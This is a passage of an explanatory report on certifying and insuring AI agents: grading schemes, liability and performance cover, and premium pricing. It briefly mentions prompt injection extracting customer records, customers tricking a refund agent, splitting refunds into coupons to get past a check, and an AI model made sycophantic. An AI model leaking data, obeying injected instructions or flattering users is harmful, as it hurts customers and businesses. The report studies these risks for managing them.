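| Exact values | $20,700 | $2,600 |
| Pass/fail | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Honors | $10,300 | $1,300 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Pass/fail is better than exact grading only when certification is expensive compared with the differences in value between agents. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the best scheme in their model is always either pass/fail or honors, never exact grading. Pass/fail can be best when certification is costly and most sellers are of low quality. As the cost approaches zero, the best scheme grades almost everyone exactly.

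Existing environmental labels are consistent with the idea that coarse grades attract volunteers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. This is weak evidence for that explanation because, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) noted in an earlier version of *Coarse Grades*, governments may choose mandatory labels where quality is easier to measure.

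The argument does not depend entirely on sellers knowing their quality. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models sellers who learn it only from the certifier. In this model, a less precise certificate can still leave the market better informed because more sellers get one. Asseyer and Weksler point out that 96% of the US dishwasher market has the coarse Energy Star label, while only about half of US municipal bonds have a detailed credit rating. The two markets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the rating's detail matters.

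For agents, the choice depends mainly on how many vendors detailed reporting would put off. Getting an AIUC-1 certificate takes roughly four to ten weeks. For a vendor with large corporate customers, that effort is probably small compared with the value of the contracts at stake, so under the model, publishing fairly detailed results would be better. A small startup might apply only if results were reported as pass or fail.

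Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model treats quality as a single number. In the 2014 version of their paper, they wrote that the model does not suit tests in which failing on any one attribute means failing overall, such as tests for hazardous chemicals. An agent that leaks customer data is a similar case, since no amount of accuracy with refunds makes up for a $5 million leak.

### When the certifier's measurement is noisy

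*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a certifier that can't measure risk perfectly. The agents in the model act inside a user's account on someone else's platform, as when a customer's own AI agent logs in to request a refund from the retailer. If a certified agent has the customer's permission, the retailer can't refuse it merely because it is automated.

The certifier sets a limit on risk, but its reading contains a random error. If it demands a high probability that an agent's reading falls within the limit, the agent's true risk has to be lower than the limit by a margin:

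true risk ≤ limit − F⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability the certifier demands, and F⁻¹(p) is the value that the measurement error stays below with probability p. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 0.1% and the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. To have a 95% chance of a reading within the limit, an agent needs a true failure rate of about 0.067%. If the standard deviation were twice as large, it would need a rate of about 0.034%. Poor measurement therefore makes the standard stricter in practice, even though the published limit stays at 0.1%.

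The certifier can still fail safe agents and pass unsafe ones. If it passes every agent whose reading is within the limit, an agent with a true rate of 0.08% fails 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.12% passes 16% of the time. Zhang and Xu therefore want appeals and retests for safe agents that fail, and monitoring, liability and suspension for unsafe agents that pass.

Zhang and Xu's model also predicts that, when the certifier measures perfectly, a vendor that would otherwise invest less in its agent invests just enough to meet the standard. Measurement noise weakens this effect somewhat, because improving the agent beyond the standard still raises its chance of passing. These results are theoretical, and Zhang and Xu present their simulations as illustrations, not as estimates for any real market.

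Publishing the measured risk and its uncertainty along with the pass-or-fail result would let buyers decide how much risk to accept. A retailer that would lose little from a wrong refund might accept an agent that narrowly failed, while a bank might reject one that narrowly passed.

### Minimums, grades and counts together

A certifier can combine a pass/fail verdict with more detailed results. For consumer software and internet-connected household products, NIST suggested a simple label that directs buyers to more information. NIST's *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer IoT Products* (2022) also allows for tiers based on a product's risk.

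For agents, a good design would set a separate minimum for each serious risk, give grades above those minimums and publish the raw counts. An invented report on the refund agent might look like this:

| Risk | Minimum | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to customer records | Current customer's record only | Met |
| Refunds above $200 | Blocked without human approval | Met; 0 of 1,000 attempts succeeded |
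| Wrong refunds in ordinary conversations | Upper bound of 0.1% | Grade C; 4 failures in 10,000 tests, upper bound 0.09% |
| Wrong refunds in disputes | Upper bound of 2% | Grade B; 6 failures in 1,000 tests, upper bound 1.2% |

The first two rows suit a pass/fail verdict because they concern hard limits that are either in place or not. The other two concern rates, which suit grades. Grade C for ordinary conversations, for example, could mean an upper bound on the rate between 0.05% and 0.1%.

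The counts let each buyer estimate its own losses. If 5% of the retailer's conversations are disputes, the estimate is about 680 wrong refunds a year, costing about $82,000. For a retailer with the same traffic but 20% disputes, it is about 1,520, costing about $182,000, even though both retailers would see the same badge and grades.

Separate minimums also give a good agent more chances to fail by bad luck. If it has a 98% chance of meeting each of ten minimums, and the results are independent, it has only an 82% chance of meeting them all. The certifier can reduce this problem by running more tests on each risk or allowing a retest under rules it sets in advance.

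Detailed reports may also discourage some vendors from applying, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model predicts. A certifier worried about this could let vendors decide whether to publish their failure counts. In the 500-test example, vendors whose agents had no failures would want to publish. If they all did, the chance that a certified agent with no published count was unreliable would rise from 5% to 19%. Vendors with one failure would then have a reason to publish too, and only those with two failures would have unpublished counts. Economists call this unraveling. Dranove and Jin warn that it often stalls in practice, because disclosure can be costly and many buyers don't notice what a seller leaves out. A buyer can encourage disclosure by asking every certified vendor for its counts.

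## What agent insurance pays and what it leaves with the buyer

Much of the agent insurance now on sale is liability insurance, which pays what the insured company legally owes someone else. The insured company is often the vendor, so when a vendor advertises that its agent is insured, the policy often covers a buyer's losses only if the vendor is legally liable for them.

### From a leak to a payment

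Suppose the refund agent sends customers' records to a stranger, the retailer loses $5 million, and the vendor has a liability policy. Several things have to be true before the insurer pays:

1. The policy covers this kind of event. A policy that covers only false statements by the agent does not help with a leak.
2. The agent caused the leak. If a hacker copied the database without going through the agent, a different policy has to respond. The agent's logs are the main evidence.
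3. The vendor is legally liable to the retailer. If the retailer ignored the vendor's instructions and gave the agent access to the whole database, the vendor may owe it nothing.
4. No exclusion applies. An insurer might, for example, exclude versions of the agent that nobody had tested.
5. The amount owed is larger than the retention, which is the first part of a loss and which the insured pays itself.

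The insurer then pays the amount above the retention, up to the policy's limit.

Insurance Journal (2025) describes AIUC's insurance as liability cover for AI vendors and their customers, so a buyer may be able to get cover of its own. But if the vendor is the only insured, the buyer generally gets nothing from the insurer unless it has a valid claim against the vendor. Whether it does depends largely on the contract between them.

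The retailer's customers will probably blame the retailer. The insurer Chubb warns risk managers that an organisation may be held responsible for an AI system's harmful output because it authorised the system and relied on it, even if the vendor contributed to the failure. For example, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance transfers accountability away from the institution using the agent. The retailer may therefore have to compensate its customers first and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

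### Who pays for the $5 million

Suppose the vendor's policy has a $50,000 retention and a $1 million limit above it. How much the retailer recovers depends on what the vendor owes and can afford.

| Vendor's position | Insurer pays | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable, with enough money | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $0 |
| Fully liable, but has only $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $3,500,000 |
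| Contract caps liability at $500,000 | $450,000 | $50,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Contract caps liability at $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $4,960,000 |
| Not liable | $0 | $0 | $5,000,000 |

With uncapped liability, the retailer depends on the vendor's finances for $4 million, which a startup may not have. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist similarly says in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that some AI developers promise to compensate customers from their own funds but may not have enough money to do so.

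With the vendor's liability capped at $500,000, the retailer would recover $500,000 even if the vendor raised its policy limit from $1 million to $10 million. With a cap of $40,000, the insurer pays nothing because the whole amount owed falls within the retention. Low caps are plausible, since Kvist's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says in the same interview that buyers of traditional software often get only some service credits when something goes wrong.

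The limit may also have to cover the vendor's other customers. If it applies to the vendor's total claims for the year, and the same fault causes leaks at 20 retailers, the $1 million comes to an average of $50,000 each. In some policies, legal fees also reduce the amount left for compensation. A buyer should ask for both the original limit and the amount remaining.

Every amount in the table would be the same whether the chance of a leak were 2.4% a year, as in the earlier example, or 24%. Transferring a risk changes who pays for a loss but does not reveal how likely the loss is. The insurer has to estimate that likelihood to set a premium, but a buyer who sees only the policy does not see the estimate.

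A retailer that already knows the chance of a leak can work out what the transfer is worth. At 2.4% a year, with the $500,000 cap and a vendor that is liable for every leak, the retailer recovers an average of $12,000 of its $120,000 expected annual loss and bears the other $108,000. If the vendor is liable for only half of the leaks, the average recovery is $6,000.

### Losses too small to claim

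Each wrong refund costs $120, less than the $50,000 retention. If the insurer treats each one as a separate claim, it pays nothing, even though 1,000 of them cost the retailer $120,000 a year. The vendor might still owe the retailer this money under their contract, but would have to pay it from its own funds.

The result may differ when many wrong refunds share a cause. In the earlier example, a faulty update caused about 960 wrong refunds in a week, costing about $115,000. Some policies treat losses from the same cause as one claim. If the vendor is liable for the whole amount and its policy has such a clause, the insurer would pay about $65,000.

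Many companies seem to absorb losses of this kind. Dattani, citing a study by the accounting firm EY, says large companies have AI losses of around a million dollars, while smaller companies lose thousands or tens of thousands. He thinks insurers may not see many of these losses, because companies write them off.

### What is public about the ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. ElevenLabs writes that its agents can now be insured "just like any other employee". One risk it says companies can now insure is an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

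In an interview that month, Kvist said the policy covers data leakage, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Companies name their three to five main risks and buy cover for them, so another vendor's policy may cover different events. The startup newsletter Why You Should Join gives a longer list for AIUC's insurance in general, including defamatory output, intellectual property problems and "faulty tool actions". A wrong refund would probably count as a faulty tool action, but the TBPN summary does not mention that category in ElevenLabs' policy.

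ElevenLabs' announcement does not name the insurer that issues the policy and pays claims, or give the policy's limit, retention or exclusions. AIUC claimed when it launched in 2025 that its policies covered up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but ElevenLabs' policy may have a different limit. If one fault affected all of the roughly three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, $50 million would come to about $17 per agent.

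It is also unclear from the announcement whether ElevenLabs' customers can claim from the insurer themselves. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover the actions of agents those customers deploy, but it might do so only by covering ElevenLabs' liability for those agents. A customer that wants the right to claim can ask whether the policy names it as an insured.

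ElevenLabs invites customers to get their own agents certified and estimates that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification. If certification is a condition of insurance, a customer's uncertified agent might not be covered.

ElevenLabs also reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, but not how many they failed.

### Who carries the losses behind AIUC's policies

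AIUC does not pay claims from its own funds. In the podcast interview, Dattani said it would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells insurance on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay AIUC based on their profit from the policies, so AIUC earns much less or nothing if losses are large. Dattani said AIUC preferred this to having its own balance sheet because established insurers can spread risk across many kinds of business.

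Later accounts, including TBPN Digest's, agree that traditional insurers hold the risk. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* names Beazley as the insurer behind AIUC's cover for ElevenLabs. The AI security firm Mindgard also names Beazley as an AIUC partner, and says AIUC earns its income from commission on premiums, possibly with an extra commission when the insurer's losses are low.

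According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that losses on certified agents would hit the company directly. Those losses would reduce AIUC's income, but they would cost the insurer far more. Suppose AIUC gets a commission of 15% of premiums and a fifth of the insurer's profit after claims and commission (these terms are invented). If premiums are $1 million and claims are $400,000, AIUC earns $150,000 in commission and $90,000 from the profit. If claims are $3 million, AIUC keeps its commission but gets no share of profit, while the insurer loses $2.15 million. Even if AIUC also had to give up its commission, the insurer would lose $2 million.

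A buyer with a claim therefore depends much more on the carrier's ability to pay than on AIUC's. The policy should name the carrier, which may not be Beazley for every AIUC client.

### Armilla's liability cover and Munich Re's performance cover

Armilla has a similar role to AIUC's. It designs AI policies and sells them on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The underwriters include Chaucer, according to *Armilla reveals purpose-built AI liability insurance amid rising legal and regulatory pressures* (Mixides, 2025). The Lloyd's profile of the company, *Armilla AI*, describes its cover as protecting both AI vendors and the companies that use AI, so the retailer could buy its own policy instead of relying on the vendor's.

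In January, Armilla (2026) raised its maximum limit to $25 million per organisation and described its cover as "all risks". In insurance, that usually means a policy covers everything it does not exclude, so a buyer should read the exclusions carefully. Armilla lists as covered claims over agents' incorrect decisions, failures to escalate, and unintended disclosures of data in a model's output. The policy also covers legal costs.

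A policy of this kind could help the retailer much more with the leak than the vendor's policy would. Suppose that $3.5 million of the $5 million is compensation and legal costs, and the rest is lost sales and repairs. With a $50,000 retention and a $5 million limit, the insurer would pay $3.45 million if it accepted the whole claim. The retailer would bear the remaining $1.55 million, compared with $4.5 million under the vendor's capped liability.

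But Armilla calls the data cover "non-breach", so the cause of the leak could matter. If the agent shows one customer another's record by mistake, that is clearly an unintended disclosure, but if an attacker uses prompt injection to extract the records, the insurer might call it a security breach that belongs under cyber insurance. The retailer should settle this before it buys the policy.

Liability insurance is a poor fit for wrong refunds, even without a retention. If the agent refunds $120 too much, the retailer loses its own money and the customer has no reason to make a claim. A customer does have a claim if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but it is usually small.

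Insurance Thought Leadership describes Munich Re's product, aiSure, as a performance warranty that pays if a model's accuracy drifts below an agreed threshold or its outputs are discriminatory. Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018.

For the refund agent, such a policy might pay for wrong refunds beyond 0.2% of conversations, or 2,000 a year. A normal year has 1,000, so the policy would pay nothing. If the check that blocks four out of five wrong refunds failed for a whole year, all 5,000 attempts would go through and cost $600,000. The insurer would pay for the 3,000 above the threshold, or $360,000, and the buyer would bear the other $240,000. The $5 million leak would not trigger a payment, because one leak in a million conversations barely changes the agent's accuracy.

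Unlike liability cover, performance cover requires someone to count the agent's errors. The count can help a buyer estimate residual risk if the vendor or insurer shares it. The threshold alone is much less useful, because an agent with a threshold of 0.2% might normally fail in 0.19% of conversations or in 0.01%.

Dattani describes another possibility, in which the insurer and the insured agree on a payment in advance. If the agent behaves in a specified way, the insurer pays, say, $1 million without waiting for a court case. The retailer would get money sooner but would still have to cover $4 million of the loss from the leak.

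### How ordinary policies treat AI

A company without specialist cover may still have some protection from its ordinary insurance. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes "silent AI risk" as the possibility that AI losses end up covered, or not covered, under policies written without AI in mind. A business may discover that it isn't covered only when it makes a claim, or may never claim for a covered loss because it wrongly assumes it is uninsured.

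Another law firm, Fenwick, says that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and that technology errors and omissions policies could cover liability for software errors. So the retailer's cyber policy might pay for the leak, and the vendor's errors and omissions policy might pay for a faulty update, even if neither policy mentions AI.

Insurers are now removing some of this silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the body behind ISO 42001), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. The consultancy EPC Group lists three versions: one broad, one limited and one for products and completed work. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, so the exclusions matter less for the refund agent than for an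 agent whose instructions could injure someone.

S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that the insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI systems such as chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says much of the problem is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether those clients have the safeguards they claim.

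Cyber insurance may matter most to the retailer. According to EPC Group, which sells help with insurers' AI requirements, Beazley, QBE and other cyber insurers are starting to cap payouts for AI-related losses at about 10% of a policy's total limit. Under a $5 million policy with a 10% cap, the insurer would pay the retailer at most $500,000 for a leak through the agent, but could pay up to $5 million if a hacker stole the same records without using AI.

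Beazley's restriction is compatible with its insuring ElevenLabs' agents, because an insurer can limit AI losses in policies it priced for other risks and still sell separate cover for them. In Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, Chaucer's head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, similarly says the partnership with Armilla aims to manage new risks without distorting existing types of cover. Companies that lose the old cover and do not buy the new one bear the uncovered AI losses themselves.

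Even a company with several policies may have trouble getting paid. Chubb notes that many AI incidents could trigger cyber, crime, liability and other policies at once. In its list of questions for brokers, Chubb asks whether an exclusion for authorised instructions could block a claim for deepfake fraud. A similar dispute could arise if a customer tricks the refund agent into paying, because the agent had the authority to issue refunds. Chubb also asks whether the controls an insurer expects are implicit conditions of cover. If they are, a retailer that switched off its refund limit might lose its cover.

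Such disputes may already be forming, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). Courts could take a long time to resolve them. Dattani says similar questions about cyber losses took years of lawsuits between insurers and their customers to resolve in the 2000s.

### Harms that money cannot make good

A payment after a leak does not make the records private again. If an agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, compensation may help the customer move house, but it cannot undo the danger or any injury already suffered. It also cannot undo injuries caused by an agent's dangerous medical advice.

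The retailer may also lose customers who no longer trust it. Liability insurance does not cover this loss, because these customers have not made a claim. Some insurers sell separate cover for lost income, but the retailer would have to show how many sales it lost because of the leak, and the payment would not restore its reputation.

Some people harmed by an agent never receive any money. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer a $40 refund, the customer is unlikely to sue and may not realise that the agent made a mistake. The agent could repeat this mistake thousands of times without any claim reaching an insurer.

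## What a premium reveals about risk

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a stronger reason than most assessors to estimate the risk well. A premium is still an imperfect measure of how dangerous an agent is, because it also includes the insurer's costs and profit and reflects only the losses the insurer has agreed to pay.

### How an insurer builds a premium

Suppose an insurer believes that there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 million on a policy. Its expected payouts are $10,000 a year. The premium also has to cover expenses, a charge for uncertainty and a profit. If these take 40% of the premium, expected payouts make up the other 60%:

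premium = expected payouts / (1 − share for everything else) = $10,000 / 0.6 ≈ $16,700

Another insurer might put the chance at only 0.5% but need 70% of the premium for everything else, perhaps because it is less sure of its estimate. Its price is $5,000 / 0.3, which is also about $16,700. The two quotes are the same even though the first insurer thinks a payout is twice as likely.

A buyer who knows only the price can therefore calculate only an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the probability of a payout. If an insurer expects a $16,700 premium to cover its claims, it must believe that the chance of a $1 million payout is at most 1.67%. This limit doesn't hold if the insurer is selling at a loss to win customers, and the insurer's estimate may also be wrong.

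The share of premiums that goes to claims, called the loss ratio, varies widely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports loss ratios for the 20 largest groups in American cyber insurance. The quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29%. At that ratio, a $16,700 premium corresponds to about $4,800 in payouts, or a 0.48% chance of a $1 million claim. In 2020, the gap between the lowest and highest quarters of groups was 74 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck, because the ratios depend on which clients happened to have claims that year.

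Prices can also change when the buyer's risk does not. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, sets a base price for expected losses, severe losses and expenses, then raises it for market panic, recent claims, the insurer's weak finances and heavy use of its capacity. Moving from no panic to full panic adds 35% if there have been no recent claims. An insurer whose capital falls ten percentage points below a set threshold charges 10% more. These figures are assumptions, but real cyber premiums also rose sharply after a surge of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021, and a company that had just improved its security could still have faced a higher price.

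### Losses that never enter the price

The vendor's policy in the earlier example has a $50,000 retention and a $1 million limit above it. Suppose the insurer considers only the retailer's $5 million leak, estimates a 2.4% chance of that leak each year, and normally needs 40% of the premium for everything except payouts.

| Situation | Expected payouts | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fully liable | $24,000 | $40,000 |
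| Vendor liable for half of all leaks | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Vendor's liability capped at $500,000 | $10,800 | $18,000 |
| Vendor fully liable, but the insurer needs 70% | $24,000 | $80,000 |

The premium is lowest when the vendor's liability is capped, although the retailer then bears $4.5 million of the loss. The chance of a leak is the same in every row, so a buyer would be wrong to take the low premium as a sign of a safe agent.

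None of these premiums includes anything for the retailer's ordinary wrong refunds, which are each too small to claim. The premiums would also be the same if the leak cost $50 million instead of $5 million, because the insurer never pays more than $1 million.

A loss can far exceed a policy's limit. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The AI tool was one step among many in an operation that lasted months (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026), so the theft doesn't show how often agents cause such losses. But a $50 million policy, the largest AIUC advertised at its launch, would have covered less than 1% of it. An insurer selling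 that policy would pay at most $50 million for either a $50 million loss or a $6.3 billion one, so it has no reason to distinguish between them when it sets the price.

### Pricing without a long claims record

Insurers normally estimate the chance of a claim from past claims, but agents have produced few so far. Suppose an insurer has covered 50 similar agents for a year each without a claim. The formula for a test run without failures gives an upper bound of about 5.8% on the yearly claim rate, at 95% confidence. At that rate, expected payouts on a $1 million policy would be $58,000 a year, almost six times the $10,000 expected at a rate of 1%.

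The insurer would need 299 policy-years without a claim to bring the bound below 1%. By then, many of the agents would have changed. Trout and colleagues expect data about agents to go out of date within months, while a claim can take a year or more to affect an insurer's estimates.

Insurers therefore need other evidence, starting with a measure of exposure, which is how much activity could go wrong. They often estimate this from a company's revenue or size. Trout and colleagues recommend measuring the company's AI use instead, for example by counting its calls to a model. If the refund agent handled twice as many conversations, it would make about twice as many wrong refunds, even if the retailer's revenue stayed the same.

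Next, the insurer needs to know how much a failure would cost. It can look at similar incidents without AI, since leaked customer records do much the same damage whether an employee or an agent leaked them. Testers can also attack the agent to find out how much harm it could do, such as how many records it can be made to disclose. For the probability of failure, Trout and colleagues suggest tests under normal working conditions. They combine these estimates in a formula:

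premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

Adjustments to the premium account for the agent's design, the sector it works in and the risk that many clients claim at once. For example, a safeguard that reliably blocks hidden instructions should earn a larger discount than a filter that an inventive attacker can get past.

This approach is reasonable, but weaknesses in the tests also make the price less reliable. After 5,000 clean tests, the retailer's agent could still leak data more than once a year. An insurer may also use the same tests that the vendor needed for its certificate. The certificate and a low premium wouldn't then be independent evidence, because a flaw in the tests could affect both.

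Expert judgement can help when tests can't measure a risk. With very little data, early insurers of nuclear power plants estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues say a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, which they attribute partly to the insurers' engineers and on-site inspections.

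This is an encouraging precedent, but only a single success with a technology that changes slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing, deploying and learning from a technology takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents. They see the shorter cycle as a chance to learn faster, but it also gives experts much less time to study any one version.

### Weighing the insurer's own record

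An insurer with some claims data and an outside estimate can combine them through credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × own claim rate + (1 − Z) × outside estimate

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) explains that the estimate moves gradually from the outside rate towards the insurer's own experience. In a standard version, Z = n / (n + k), where n is the number of policy-years. The constant k is large when claims depend mostly on chance and small when clients really differ in risk.

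Suppose outside experts put the yearly claim rate at 3%, and the insurer has its 50 policy-years without a claim. If k is 200, Z is 0.2 and the estimate is 2.4%. If k is 50, Z is 0.5 and the estimate is 1.5%. On a $1 million policy, if 40% of the premium goes to everything other than expected claims, the premium is $40,000 with the first estimate and $25,000 with the second. Two insurers with the same record and the same outside advice could quote very different prices because they disagree about k, and with so few claims they have little data to settle the disagreement.

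### When one fault causes many claims

Insurers rely on pooling, which makes the average claim more predictable as they add customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%.

Now suppose all the retailers' agents use the same model. There is a 0.5% chance each year that a faulty update causes a claim at every retailer, and the rest of each retailer's risk is still independent. Each retailer's chance of a claim is still 1%, and the insurer's expected payouts are still $10 million a year. But after a faulty update, the insurer would owe $1 billion.

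| Retailers covered | Typical variation in the average claim if independent | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $71,000 |
| 1,000 | $3,100 | $70,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $70,000 |

The typical variation is the standard deviation of the insurer's yearly payout per retailer. When claims are independent, adding retailers steadily reduces it. With the shared fault, it barely changes. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, derive the level at which it stops falling:

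variance of the average claim → q × (1 − q) × (average claim with the fault − average claim without it)²

Here q is the yearly chance of the shared fault. The number of customers does not appear, so adding customers does not solve the insurer's problem.

The insurer needs capital to pay claims after such a fault. Suppose it holds an extra $200 million, and its investors require a return 5 percentage points a year higher than that money earns. This costs $10 million a year, or $10,000 per retailer, which is as much as the expected payouts. The premium rises even though no retailer is more likely to have a claim, and the $200 million would still cover only a fifth of the $1 billion.

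The insurer could instead exclude claims caused by a faulty model. This would halve its expected payouts and, if 40% of the premium still covered everything else, cut the premium from about $16,700 to $8,300. Each retailer's agent would be just as risky, but the retailer or its vendor would bear half of that risk without insurance. The exclusion could also cause disputes, since the insurer would need detailed logs to establish whether a mistake began in the model or in the vendor's software.

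The likelihood of such shared failures is hard to estimate. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for about 80% of the market. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic. The change could have simultaneously affected every product that used the updated model. Even without shared software, a single court ruling could make many insured companies liable for the same kind of mistake.

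Some features of the market reduce the danger. Model companies offer several types of model that fail in different ways, they can fix faults quickly, and most developers have a backup from another company. A backup helps most when a model stops working, and less when the refund agent keeps running but pays the wrong customers unnoticed. Trout and colleagues think insurers can currently manage the risk with exclusions and coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars, but they expect the risk to grow quickly.

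### Pricing what an agent does

A single price for every user of a product reflects the average risk of the group. Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task instead, using the agent's log of actions, or trace, together with the customer's assets and the policy's terms. They rate every action on five qualities:

- irreversibility, or how hard the action is to undo
- reach, or how many files, records or people it could affect
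- uncertainty, or how unsure the agent is about what to do
- timing, or when in the task the action happens
- attribution, or how clearly the logs would link a loss to the agent

The score for an action is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four factors. Reading an order record has an irreversibility of 0, so its score is always 0. Irreversibility is 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.

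In one worked example, a coding agent repairs how a program reads dates and then changes a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files and score 0, while the database change scores 0.621. The method combines the average score with the highest scores and converts the result into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which Xu and colleagues use as a measure of severe losses, is about $18,327. The premium is:

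1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

The charge for severe losses makes up 45% of this price. The insurer chooses the weight on this charge, which is 0.3 here. At a weight of 1.0, which Xu and colleagues also simulated, insuring the same task would cost about $25,150.

They tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. They also used 10,037 public security incidents to check that their categories of loss were broad enough. Experts audited the labels on 300 traces and accepted 295 without changes. On the simulated tasks, the average pricing error fell from about $17,700 with one price per product to $569 with trace pricing.

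That improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the simulation generated each agent's actions from its true chance of failure, which guaranteed that the traces would be informative. In a separate check on 5,000 real coding traces, the score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dollar losses attached to the real traces came from rules, since no suitable record of insurance claims exists.

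More accurate prices alone left severe losses unchanged. On the real coding traces, severe losses fell by 72% when the method also selected risky tasks for review or isolation before the agent could do damage, which it did for 18.8% of tasks. Similarly, an accurate premium would not stop the refund agent from issuing wrong refunds, but holding suspicious payments for approval might.

Xu and colleagues warn that their work is not "a calibrated insurance price for any specific AI provider". For the refund agent, for example, the default settings give even a task with a risk score of zero a 4.7% chance of failure, which is 47 times the rate at which the agent lets through wrong refunds. An insurer would have to recalibrate the method with data from similar agents. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, which could include an agent that issues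 refunds but not an agent that can do almost anything.

Chen prices each action before the agent carries it out. The agent has a budget of risk capital, and the system blocks or downgrades any action priced above what remains. In four test settings, the budget needed to allow half of the agent's weighted actions ranged from 289 units for a refund simulator to 6,457 for a database agent. Chen also found that ten $50 coupons could get past a check that would stop a single $500 refund, and fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer. The live trial was small, with three models, two tasks and five runs of each setup. The prices are mainly a way to control the agent, and an insurer could not use them as premiums without real loss data.

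### The case for insuring agents at scale

Trout and colleagues argue that by 2030 companies could buy insurance for AI agents with limits in the billions of dollars, with several insurers each covering a layer of the loss. The lead author works at AIUC, which would profit from such a market, but the contributors also include insurers, academics and employees of AI companies. Not all contributors endorse every claim.

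Part of Trout and colleagues' case is that agents seem to be failing less often relative to how much people use them. From 2023 to 2025, AIUC's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. This implies an 80% fall in incidents per unit of use over two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and public incident reports miss failures that nobody notices. They also find that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from disputes over an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths.

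The stronger argument is that insurers have helped make other risks easier to insure. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists pooled claims data to find safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices received discounts of 15% to 25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to about one in 100,000 by the 1990s. Other improvements in medicine probably contributed, but the example shows how shared claims data can support both safer practices and cheaper insurance.

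For the forecast to come true, insurers would have to share data on incidents, build models of failures that affect many clients, agree on clear policy wording and support common standards for agents. They would also need to test agents regularly, monitor them between renewals and investigate failures well enough to learn from them. Trout and colleagues think governments should require companies to disclose severe incidents, because few would volunteer information that could damage their reputation.

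Competition makes these conditions hard to meet. An insurer with better data can choose the safest clients and has little reason to share that data with rivals. Cyber insurance has had this problem for years. For businesses that have it, it covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will cooperate sooner on insuring agents, since private data about a fast-changing technology quickly loses its value. If insurers pooled their data, they could check premiums against actual losses across many deployments, which no buyer can do with a single quote.

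Even then, private insurance would have limits. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to handle catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For losses above about $50 billion, such as those from an AI-assisted biological attack, they expect governments to provide most of the cover. They also doubt insurers can ever price criminal misuse well, because criminals adapt and the prospect of a payout can encourage attacks.

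## Who checks the assessors, and whether their results predict losses

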